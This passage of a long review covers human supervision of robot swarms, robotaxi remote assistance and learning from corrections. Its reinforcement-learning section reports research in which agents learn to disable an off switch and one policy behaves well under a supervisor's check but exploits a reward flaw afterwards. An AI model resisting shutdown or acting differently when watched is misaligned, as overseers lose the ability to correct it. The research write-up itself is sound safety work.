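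Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were above the threshold for overload, but the share was much higher in some periods. On 16 November the team launched as many vehicles as possible for visiting officials, and the commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates during the first 35 minutes. Many vehicles blocked one another over the launch area. The commander would normally have waited for the vehicles to resolve this on their own, but stepped in early because people were watching.

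DARPA had made such jams likely by keeping the launch zone small. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains that the agency did this deliberately so that teams would have to work out how to get a large swarm moving. Adams and colleagues describe a typical plan that divided the town into regions and launched each region's drones on a separate signal. Like Waymo's return in waves, this lets an operator avoid starting every machine at once.

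The longest spells of overload had more to do with faults and missing information than with the number of robots in action:

- On 16 November the commander was overloaded for 3 minutes and 35 seconds while trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which the mock enemies had disabled and which needed new batteries.
- On 17 November the radio network kept failing. The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came before the main mission had even started, while the commander was trying to send commands through a faulty system.
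- Later that day, drones of an older model began to fall out of the sky almost immediately after launch, probably because of strong gusts. The display was receiving no data from the vehicles, and about six minutes passed before the commander could start ordering the drones back.

These workload measurements could be too low or too high. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an older model for visual workload, even though watching was a large part of the job. Stress probably made the commanders' physical workload look higher than it was. The commanders usually rated their own workload below the estimates. Both had helped build the system and used it for several hours every week, so the results show what experts could do and are weak evidence of how an ordinary soldier would perform after a short course.

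"A single human" also refers only to the person giving the commands. Other people watched for danger in the field, changed batteries and walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another swarm, built for the same programme, that had five human roles. The swarm's operator could ask a "swarm health engineer" to investigate a fault or take charge of a single robot. This keeps the operator's interactions short by passing the remaining work to someone else.

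OFFSET seems to show that one trained person, supported by a team, can direct a swarm of about a hundred robots, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that the person can deal with a hundred individual failures.

### Ways to prevent a backlog

The most direct remedy is to reduce the number of requests. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was young and was now adjusting them to its larger fleet. In the constructed example, cutting requests from 200 a minute to 130 stops the backlog from growing. But each request removed also removes a human check. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not published how many of them the cars made without asking, so the figure doesn't show how safe the unconfirmed crossings were.

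If one person can answer for many cars at once, the cars can send fewer requests without losing human judgement. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that every car there has the reason the signals are dark. This is equivalent to OFFSET's group commands. It works best when all the cars need the same answer. A regional mark can't indicate whether a police officer is directing traffic at the junction a car is approaching, and this may differ from one junction to the next.

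To use group commands, the operator must also be able to trust the software to choose the right machines. One OFFSET commander who lacked this trust, and so had to select every vehicle by hand, reported feeling "red lined." In one case the commander had instructions to launch only simulated drones, but the software could also assign real ones, and a mistake might have endangered people in the launch area.

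*Triage*, which means helping the most urgent cases first, can make each answer more useful, though it doesn't increase the number of requests agents can answer. Suppose one car is stuck at a junction with five others behind it, and all six have asked for help. If an agent frees the front car first, all six may be able to move after 30 seconds. If the agent helps the others first, nothing moves for three minutes. A car blocking an ambulance should come before all six, but the agent may learn about the ambulance only from a telephone call.

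Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that it was creating a "triage-type" system, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, so it is hard to judge how much better triage might have reduced the delays. From 1 July 2026, a California law required companies to have a telephone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. To meet that limit during a surge, a company probably has to keep some staff free to answer the telephone even while cars are waiting.

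Having reserve staff helps if they start quickly. At 200 requests a minute, 30 extra agents would stop the backlog from growing. But if they start after 20 minutes, 1,200 requests will be waiting, and the team can only keep that number steady. With 60 extra agents, clearing the backlog would take another 20 minutes. Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which could help extra agents start sooner. KQED reports that at the hearing, Waymo's representatives described a system that brings in more agents as demand rises, but couldn't say how many people it had added for surges.

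In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should make companies provide backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman would also require further permits once a fleet passes a certain size. This seems reasonable, because a fleet ten times as large can produce ten times as many requests from one blackout. But a permit based only on the number of agents would not account for an earthquake that cuts the radio link, since no number of agents could then reach the cars.

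For that case, the cars need to be able to wait without causing harm. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey's office that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If every vehicle could do this, a backlog would mostly just delay passengers and freight. Waiting safely is harder in a city, where hundreds of cars may be looking for kerb space at once, and the car that most needs to move may already be surrounded by stopped cars.

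## What intervention does to team performance

An operator who answers every request in time doesn't necessarily improve the team's results, and a log of successful interventions isn't enough to show whether the results improved. Suppose an operator frees a stuck robot three times during a search, and the robot finds two objects after each rescue. Judging by the log, the operator's help led to six finds, but the robots might have reached four of those objects later without help. If so, and if the operator also overlooked an object in another robot's images during the rescues, the team is only one object better off. To measure the net effect, researchers have to run the same machines with and without the operator's direction.

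Evaluators have to choose which outcomes to measure. A team directed by an operator may find more objects but report them later, or finish sooner but cause more damage, so a single score can hide the drawbacks of the operator's help.

### Search robots with and without direction

Robinson and colleagues came closest to a direct test, using the CSIRO team's robots. They first examined logs from four hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland. The operators had driven robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, and sending robots to new areas had led to two extra finds out of 16. The robots had needed so little direction that it seemed worth testing them with none.

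The main experiment took place at an outdoor test site in Brisbane, on three courses with 16 hidden objects each, including ropes, drills and a mannequin standing in for a survivor. Two operators each completed every course twice, for 30 minutes each time, with three or four robots. In the first run, the operator could direct the robots in any way. In the second, the robots explored by themselves and the operator only confirmed what they found. Safety staff followed the robots and could stop one that was about to cause damage.

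| All six runs of each kind | Directed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from the review to the report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
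| Safety stops, including one fall | 2 | 3 |

The directed teams found more and covered about 11% more ground, although the operators drove robots by hand for only about two minutes per run. The safety figures are weak evidence either way, because one more accident would have made them equal.

The totals hide how uneven the benefit was. The run-by-run records give these numbers of objects reported within the 30 minutes:

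| Course and operator | Directed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |

The autonomous column adds up to 79, but the published total is 81. The difference seems to be two objects on course 2 that the second operator reported about a minute after time ran out. Without those two, the directed teams were 11 objects ahead, and seven of the 11 came from one pair of runs.

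In that pair, an added obstacle had left a narrow gap on the course. During the autonomous run, a robot got through the gap, but its software created no new task on the far side, so it didn't continue. The operator thought that driving it a little further or placing a couple of waypoints would have got it exploring again. The team detected nothing new between about 12 and 25 minutes into the run. It also lost a robot for the last seven minutes, after the robot pulled at some temporary fencing and a safety pilot stopped it.

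On the same course, the second operator's autonomous team found twice as many objects as the first operator's, and as many as his own directed team. Direction therefore added seven objects for the first operator and none for the second. The difference probably depended on whether the robots happened to get past the difficult places. On course 3, the second operator's autonomous team detected its last object about four minutes sooner than his directed team.

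Both operators said that watching the autonomous runs had made them trust the robots more. One had taken over at a tight doorway during his directed run because the software was wasting time there. After seeing the robots get through by themselves, he thought taking over would probably have done more damage. The operators had already damaged hardware this way in an earlier cave run outside the experiment, when they lost confidence in the software, took control and made the robots roll over.

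The operators also sometimes intervened for reasons unrelated to the robots. One said he wanted to intervene more on a day when he was in a bad mood after trouble with the equipment.

### What directing cost the operators

The operators rated the mental and physical demands, the time pressure and the effort significantly higher when they directed the robots than in the autonomous runs, but they didn't rate their own performance significantly better.

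Intervening also seems to have taken time away from reporting. In the first pair of runs, a robot in the directed team detected the survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't report the find until 13 minutes and 50 seconds into the run. The autonomous team took more than four minutes to detect the survivor, but its operator reported the find at 7 minutes and 44 seconds. A rescue service might prefer to hear about a survivor six minutes sooner than to learn the location of another drill. This was the most extreme case, however. In the other three pairs with complete times, the two teams' reports came within about a minute and a half of each other, and the directed team reported first in two of them.

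The operators weren't told to report quickly, so they could perhaps have reduced the delay. An operator who confirmed finds in the autonomous run had also searched the same course earlier that day, with the objects in the same places, so he may have recognized them faster. If the delay is real, though, more robots would probably make it worse. Robinson's team suggests that operators could supervise fewer robots, or leave directing them to others and concentrate on responding to what the robots find.

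### How much the trials can show

The fixed order had the advantage that operators did the directed run before they knew where the objects were, so they could not send the robots straight to them. Knowing the locations could still help them confirm finds in the autonomous run that followed, so the order may have slightly favoured autonomy.

The robots' detectors produced so many false alarms that an operator had to check them even in the autonomous runs. The comparison is therefore limited to what a person adds by directing robots when someone is needed anyway to check the results. In the directed runs, operators could also correct a detection with the wrong label or position, which the rules forbade in the autonomous runs. The first operator corrected at least one object this way and thought the team could not have scored it otherwise. Part of the difference in finds may therefore come from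 corrected reports rather than from where the robots went.

Another part of the set-up probably made human direction look less useful than it is. The researchers placed the radio relays on the course beforehand because the robots couldn't decide where to drop them. In an unknown tunnel, the operator would have to choose where they go, and an autonomous team might lose contact altogether.

Both operators had about 100 runs of experience with the system, so the results don't apply to ordinary users. There were also only six pairs of runs, of which three were ties and three favoured direction. If direction made no difference, all three untied pairs would still favour it one time in eight. The trials are better evidence of how direction can help, by getting a robot past a place where its software fails, than of how much it helps on average.

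### Changing a schedule for several vehicles

In the CSIRO trials, the operator directed robots as they moved. Missy Cummings and her colleagues at MIT instead studied operators who mostly changed a schedule. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues simulated three aircraft, one of them armed, and an uncrewed boat. The vehicles had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

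The vehicles divided the work by bidding, but only for tasks on a list the operator had approved. The software regularly offered a new schedule, which the operator could accept, reject or try to improve by dragging in other tasks. If there wasn't enough time or fuel for a task, it dropped back out of the schedule. Operators could also mark areas for the vehicles to search.

The researchers compared nine people who changed about 30% of the schedules with a "perfectly obedient" human operator who accepted every schedule, never added a search and usually responded within half a second. The obedient operator's results show roughly what the planner could do without human judgement.

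| Measure | Effect of operators who changed the plan |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every prompting rate, and up to 50% more |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant gain at 120 |
| Time for which the team kept track of targets | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The operators may have had an advantage in searching because they could see the whole map, while the software compared possible routes only four waypoints ahead. The software's range was limited because the number of routes grows exponentially. If a vehicle has five choices at each waypoint, there are 625 routes of four steps but about 390,000 of eight. The software could therefore miss a promising area just beyond its range. An operator could send a vehicle there without comparing all the routes, and could judge when an area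 was worth a second visit.

Once the team had found a target, the remaining work followed clear rules. The software calculated when to revisit the target and kept the armed aircraft nearby until the operator approved an attack. Approval still required human judgement, but changing the schedule didn't improve the result.

The 50% figure comes from only nine of the experiment's 31 participants, those who followed the instructions and considered new schedules when the software prompted them. These nine also performed significantly better than the other 22. The figure therefore shows what the best-performing third of the participants could add to the planner, and an average participant might not have beaten the obedient operator.

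### How often to ask the operator

Prompts to replan can affect team performance. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that rapid replanning could raise the operator's workload and worsen the team's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and ordered their own rapid changes also increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

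If an operator needs ten seconds to compare two schedules, the comparisons take up a third of the mission when prompts come every 30 seconds and a twelfth when they come every two minutes. Longer intervals also left the vehicles more time to search, because they searched when they had no other tasks, and new tracking tasks had to wait for the operator to approve the next schedule. This probably explains why the obedient operator's team covered more ground as prompts became rarer, until the other operators no longer had a significant advantage in area searched.

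An operator might be able to choose a better interval between prompts than the designer. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial that set the interval from one second to six minutes, or turned the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

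People changed the interval between prompts in 62% of sessions, but the starting value still influenced them. The average interval was 65 seconds in sessions that started at 30 seconds and 102 seconds in those that started at 120. Many people shortened the longest interval, perhaps because they were bored. Workload was about the same in all three conditions, whereas more frequent prompts had raised it in the earlier experiment, which used fixed intervals.

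The dial didn't remove the effect on performance. Teams found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the session started with the dial at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds. The area they searched didn't differ significantly between starting settings.

It is unclear why the starting value mattered so much. The operators considered new schedules about equally often in all three conditions, and their average prompt setting didn't correlate significantly with performance. Perhaps the early interruptions disrupted their work before they adjusted the dial. Differences between the scenarios, which were similar in difficulty, may also have contributed. The experiment supports choosing a default cautiously, but it doesn't establish that 45 seconds is the right interval for another system.

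### Less work, but harder to follow

Another way to reduce the operator's work is to give the machine larger tasks. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested whether this alone improves the team's results. In a computer game, 24 students each worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The players couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in their current room.

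Every student played with four versions of the agent. The first needed a command for each small action, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second combined some of these actions. The third could search for a block of a given colour by itself, while the student decided which colour to look for and when to deliver the block. The fourth needed only one command and did everything else on its own.

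As the agent did more by itself, students gave fewer commands and found it less demanding to work with, but they also had more trouble telling what it was doing and what it would do next. With the fourth version, both players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort, and the agent blocked the student's way into a room far more often. The teams lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them with the fourth version, even though the agent never made a mistake.

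The effect on the overall result is less clear. Average completion times were shortest at an intermediate level of autonomy, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers also point out that the most autonomous version wasn't the fastest for 83% of the students, though chance alone would put that figure at about 75% if all four versions were equally good.

Students had a clearer preference, with 15 of the 24 saying the team did best with the third version and only four choosing the fourth. One liked that the third was "automatic, but still have control". The agent was busier with each increase in autonomy, but the teams didn't finish significantly sooner, so a machine's activity is a poor measure of how much it contributes.

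The researchers had deliberately built an agent that reported only when it finished a task, and not where it was going or which block it had chosen. Each increase in autonomy also removed the more detailed commands, so the students lost some control as well as information. The experiment can't separate these two effects, and a highly autonomous agent that shared its plan might have done much better.

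An intermediate level of automation has worked best elsewhere too. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Ruff and colleagues in which performance improved most when the automation asked for consent before acting, compared with manual control and full autonomy. The best level probably depends on the task, though, because asking for consent is of little use if the operator has no time to consider the request.

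### An autopilot that avoids threats itself

In a flight-simulator study at Georgia Tech, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested what happens when a machine takes over a safety task from a busy person. The 28 participants sat in a mock aircraft cabin and identified ships off a coast while an autopilot flew the aircraft. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons.

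One version of the autopilot followed a fixed search pattern, even through dangerous areas, unless the participant set a different waypoint. The other avoided the danger zones itself, using a *control barrier function*. This is a number h that is positive outside a danger zone and zero at its edge. In a simplified version, h is the distance to the edge, and the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

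where k sets how quickly the aircraft may approach. If k is 0.5 per minute, an aircraft 4 kilometres from the edge may approach at up to 2 kilometres a minute. At 1 kilometre it may approach at only half a kilometre a minute, and at the edge it can't go any closer. The autopilot looks for the command that is closest to the intended course and obeys this rule for every enemy ship.

When the ships were few and slow, both versions took hardly any damage. With more and faster ships, participants often failed to steer the first version clear in time, and the second usually took much less damage. Its missions took longer because the aircraft flew around the danger zones, but it still did better on a score that weighted time and damage equally. An operator of a cheap uncrewed aircraft might accept more damage to finish sooner.

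The safer autopilot could fail when several ships closed in, because sometimes no command satisfied the rule for all of them. The software then continued towards the danger without a warning. Participants could have set a new waypoint, but some didn't set one in time, and the aircraft took heavy damage.

These failures also weaken the claim that the safer autopilot made results more predictable. That claim is based on the *interquartile range*, the spread of the middle half of the scores. When there were many ships, the range was 0.057 with the safer autopilot and 0.163 with the other. This measure leaves out the worst quarter of the results, where the worst failures would be, so it shows that typical missions became more predictable even though rare bad ones still occurred.

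Participants also seemed to know less about the situation after flying with the safer autopilot. With many ships, 44.4% answered a question about the situation correctly, compared with 70.3% after flying with the simpler autopilot. But the questions differed, and the one used with the safer autopilot may have been harder. In the researchers' examples, participants had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area after flying with the safer autopilot, and estimate the number of red targets after flying with the simpler one. Eye tracking gave no sign that people looked at the screen less when the autopilot avoided threats.

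A companion paper by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, analyses four autopilot behaviours with 27 participants. It appears to draw on the same sessions, so the two papers should probably count as one experiment. One of the added behaviours treated the participant's waypoints as requests and sometimes refused them without explaining why, which caused the most frustration. Another offered a new search route for the participant to accept or reject. When there were many ships, participants answered more of the situation questions correctly with this behaviour than with the other three. Reviewing a proposed route may have made them look at where the ships were.

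The companion paper found no clear link between participants' awareness and mission time or damage. With 27 participants and one question after each mission, it could easily have missed a link. Even so, measuring an operator's knowledge of the situation can't replace measuring what the team achieves.

### When direction improved the result

The clearest benefits came when operators could use information that the software couldn't. In Brisbane, an operator could see more to explore beyond a gap where the software had stopped creating tasks. In the MIT simulation, operators could consider waypoints beyond the planner's limit of four. In both cases, operators only needed to give a brief instruction, and the machines carried out the remaining work.

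Operators made little difference when the software already had the information it needed and a reliable method, as in tracking a known target. The same seems true of some newer systems, such as Claude Code. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment with it, human approval would have added little to the automatic check. The operator's skill also matters. In the 2026 tunnel simulation by Jiang and colleagues, only the more experienced people clearly helped the robot.

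Operators caused some of the harm by taking over a task that the machine was doing adequately, as in the cave where the robots rolled over. They can also do harm without giving a bad command, if directing machines or answering prompts keeps them from work that only they can do. In the Georgia Tech failures, by contrast, the damage came from people failing to intervene. An alarm might have prevented much of that damage, because the software could have detected that it had no safe command left.

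An operator's average contribution therefore depends heavily on how often the machines fail badly. If a search team gets stuck in one run out of six, and an operator's help then adds seven objects, as it did on course 2, the average gain is about 1.2 objects per run. The team still benefits if directing the robots also makes the operator miss an average of half an object per run. But if better software reduces the failures to one run in 20, the help adds only 0.35 objects per run, and constant direction does more harm than good. The operator should then leave the robots alone most of the time, but still needs to notice when they get stuck.

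## How a learning system changes when people intervene

If a robot learns from experience, an operator who frees it when it is stuck may also be training it. The intervention becomes part of that experience and can change what the robot does weeks later, when nobody is intervening.

*Reinforcement learning* trains software by trial and error. The software gets a numerical reward based on what happens, and it estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. It tries different actions, updates its estimates, and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

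### How an override gets into the estimates

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital can take route A, which earns 10 points, or route B, which earns 6. On half of the trips along A, the operator stops the robot partway to let a bed through, and the trip earns nothing. If the software attributes these zeros to route A, it values A at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and moves the robot to B. This lasting change is a side effect, because the operator only wanted the corridor clear for a minute. If the software instead attributes the zeros to stopping, the action the robot carried out, A keeps its value of 10 and the robot goes on using it.

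Two standard algorithms differ in this way. *Q-learning* and *SARSA* both keep an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and update it after every step:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the next situation, whereas SARSA uses the estimate for the action the robot actually takes next.

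Suppose route A has two steps and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Choosing A at the fork earns nothing. Halfway along, continuing earns 10 and stopping earns 0. Q-learning values the choice of A at 10 because the best action halfway is to continue. SARSA averages over the actions actually taken halfway, so its estimate for A settles around 5.

Q-learning has this protection only if the log contains the action the operator imposed, not just the one the software proposed. If the log records that the robot continued and earned nothing, the estimate for continuing falls to 5, and Q-learning abandons route A as well.

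### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar case, in which a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. These interruptions make sorting look like the better job to the robot, although the designers wanted it to go out.

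A learner is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't stop it from eventually choosing the actions that would be best with no further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property but SARSA doesn't. SARSA gains it with a small change that makes the update use the next action the learner's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

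The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many situations, and the robot can get from any of them to any other. This rules out accidents that it can't recover from.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits, and the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable pace.
- The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, despite the interruptions.
- When the operator presses the button, the robot obeys with a probability that may start below 1 and rises towards 1.

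The last assumption is awkward in practice because it requires a stop button that sometimes does nothing. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the robot could ignore the button 10% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 1% of the time after 10,000. Other settings make the button more reliable but slow exploration. If the button always works and the operator always presses it in the same place, the robot may never try some actions there, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorems also apply only in the limit, to software that keeps its estimates in a table. They don't establish how long the bias lasts or cover the large neural networks that control many newer robots.

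Operators sometimes want a robot to learn from being interrupted. If an operator kept stopping a hospital robot on route A because the floor was wet, a safely interruptible robot, which ignores interruptions when it learns, would still prefer A. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right reward, so an interruption contains no new information about which route is better. When an interruption does contain such information, the designers have to change the reward or train the robot on the correction.

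### Learners that disable the off switch

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to anything that changes an action between the software's choice and its execution, such as a human override, a safety filter or a damaged motor. Their model adds one rule to the standard description of a learning problem. The rule gives the probability of each executed action, given the situation and the software's policy.

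The experiments tested four algorithms on two small simulated grids adapted from earlier work by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first detours to disable the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on the way for a small reward, but many of its later moves become random, which makes the goal harder to reach.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
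|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| SARSA, using the next action its own policy would choose | No | Yes |
| SARSA, using the next action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which adjust the whole policy to raise total reward | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved correctly in both tasks. Those that ignored changes to their actions left the switch alone but failed to predict the whisky's effects, while those that took the changes into account avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. They disabled it because doing so led to more reward, which required no wish to stay switched on.

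Designers can sometimes handle both the whisky and the off switch correctly by choosing which action the software logs. If it records the move it intended while drunk, the stumbling counts as a consequence of drinking, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, it should record the action the supervisor imposed. Logging the intended action hurt the hospital robot, but it is useful when the robot's actions change because of damage it should avoid.

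Langlois and Everitt also proved that Q-learning and the modified SARSA converge to a policy that ignores such changes, if they explore enough. Ordinary SARSA converges only if a stable solution exists, and in some problems there is none. In another simulated task, a supervisor checked the agent's policy before letting it act for real. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the check and exploited a flaw in the reward afterwards. These are tiny problems, but they are a reason to be careful with methods that simply maximize total reward under supervision. (Software that has finished learning can have trouble too, since Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, found more collisions after handback in simulated drones.)

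### Learning from another robot's overrides

Interrupting one learner can change what others learn, even if each would be safely interruptible alone. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam is in the front car and Bob is in the one behind. Both cars learn from a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for driving too close. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car can therefore earn more reward by tailgating. As a result, Adam may be afraid to brake on a snowy day, even though his brakes still work.

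A version of the game in their proof shows how this happens. Two robots each choose the left or right tunnel and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. The second robot would always go left, but the operator sends it right on 80% of runs. If the first robot learns only from its own choices, it estimates that going left earns 0.2 points on average and going right earns 0.8, so it learns to go right. When the operator stops intervening, the second robot goes left while the first still goes right, and they earn nothing.

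El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a two-part condition called *dynamic safe interruptibility*. First, interruptions must still let the robots try every action in every situation infinitely often. Second, given the current estimates, the situation and the action, how an estimate changes must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

They proved that robots can meet this condition if they observe one another's actions and keep an estimate for every combination of actions. In the tunnel game, "both left" is then worth 1 and "one left, one right" is worth 0, however often the operator steps in. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of robots. Ten robots with four actions each have more than a million combinations in every situation.

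A simpler remedy is to tell every robot when any of them has been interrupted, and have them discard those steps. The first robot would then learn only from the 20% of runs without an override, and would value left at 1. But discarding data can bias learning if the operator interrupts because of how a step turned out. For instance, if the operator interrupts when the robot reaches a blocked exit, removing those steps can make the exit look never blocked. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that interruptions don't depend on the outcome.

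These results are theorems about small tables of estimates, and no experiments accompany them. They also guarantee less than the name may suggest, because interruptions can still lead robots to visit some situations more often than others and so favour one stable pattern of behaviour over another.

### Corrections as training data

Researchers who study interruptibility try to keep overrides from affecting what a robot learns, but many robotics researchers want the robot to learn from corrections.

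The simplest way for a robot to learn from people is to copy recorded demonstrations, but a small mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes more mistakes. If the robot errs with probability ε at each step along the expert's path, the extra loss over a task of T steps can be as high as T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot acts, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The software retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. They proved that the robot's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, if the software can imitate the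 expert well in the situations it meets and the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. They tested the method on two video games, including a racing game with a human expert.

DAgger is awkward for a human expert, who has to give the right steering command while the software drives, or while control switches back and forth at random. People rely on seeing the effects of their actions, and without that feedback they may overcorrect. The software then learns the overcorrection. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide when to take over and when to hand back control. The system records the human's actions only while the human has full control.

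Kelly and colleagues tested a human-gated version of DAgger on a driving task in which a car had to weave between parked cars. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. They also briefly tested a real car with simulated obstacles. After training on demonstrations alone, the car left the road six times and had one collision. After training with DAgger, it left the road once and had one collision. It did neither after training with the human-gated version. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to prove much.

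The takeovers also helped identify situations that the software was likely to handle badly. The software consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much their outputs differed each time the driver took control. They used the values from the later takeovers to set a threshold. In simulation, collisions were about 12 times as frequent when the car started in a situation where the difference was above the threshold as when it was below. The software could perhaps use such a threshold to request help, though Kelly and colleagues didn't test that.

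*RLIF* (2023) describes reinforcement learning that derives its reward from an expert's decision to intervene, so the software learns to avoid what led to the intervention. The expert doesn't have to demonstrate the best action, which is useful because people can often see that a robot is doing badly without being able to steer it well themselves.

It is harder to tell which action led to the intervention. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's latest action was about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't. People tended to step in after the robot had made little progress for a while, like the operator who gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds. A penalty on the last action before the takeover may therefore fall on a harmless one, when the real mistake came much earlier.

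This finding also weakens some of the simulated evidence. Researchers often develop these methods with a program that simulates the human and reacts at once to a bad action. Teegavarapu and colleagues built one that reacts to stalled progress instead, and tests with it ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people. Rankings from the older kind of simulated human matched less closely. Only four people took part in the human tests, so the perfect match may be partly luck.

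### Before and after corrections on real robots

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared robots before and after correction. In its system, PHIL, the operator wears a headset that draws the robot arm's planned path for the next second and a half over the real workspace, so the operator can take over before a mistake happens. During the takeover, the software keeps predicting what it would have done. Training then teaches it to prefer the operator's movement to its own rejected plan from the same position.

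The robot had first learned each task from 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. The table shows average success across these three starting points. Each single-task figure is based on 75 attempts. Each method used corrections from only five practice runs per starting point.

| Task | Before corrections | After ordinary corrections (HG-DAgger) | After early corrections (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 43% | 45% | 69% |
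| Put a carrot in a pot and close the lid | 51% | 60% | 67% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 1% | 68% | 95% |
| Average | 32% | 58% | 77% |

Five runs with corrections made a large difference, especially on the lemon task, where the robot had almost always failed. But the last two columns differ in both the timing of the corrections and the way the software learns from them.

Further tests with a different robot controller compared early and late corrections under different training methods. When the software simply copied the corrections, early ones gave better results than late ones on two tasks, worse on one and equal on another. When it also learned from the rejected plans, early corrections were better on all four tasks. For folding a towel, success was 68% with early corrections and 36% with late ones. Mixing early and late corrections improved every task under simple copying, but under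 PHIL's method success fell to between 0% and 20%. Corrections that suit one training method can sharply lower success with another, so a company that stores its operators' takeovers for later training should also record how and when they happened.

Other real-robot results point the same way, though they are harder to attribute to the corrections:

- *π∗0.6* (2025) reports about half as many failures in tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On some of the harder tasks, the robots also got through more than twice as much work in the same time. Their training combined human corrections with practice on their own, so the corrections deserve only part of the credit.
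- *UniIntervene* (2026) compares two methods that both use human help on five tasks with a robot arm. The newer one improved average success by 8.6% and needed 57% fewer interventions.
- Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, and it succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts. It also poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of 10 attempts. With the best rival method, which also learned from corrections, the figures were 0% and 30%.

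### What corrections teach by accident

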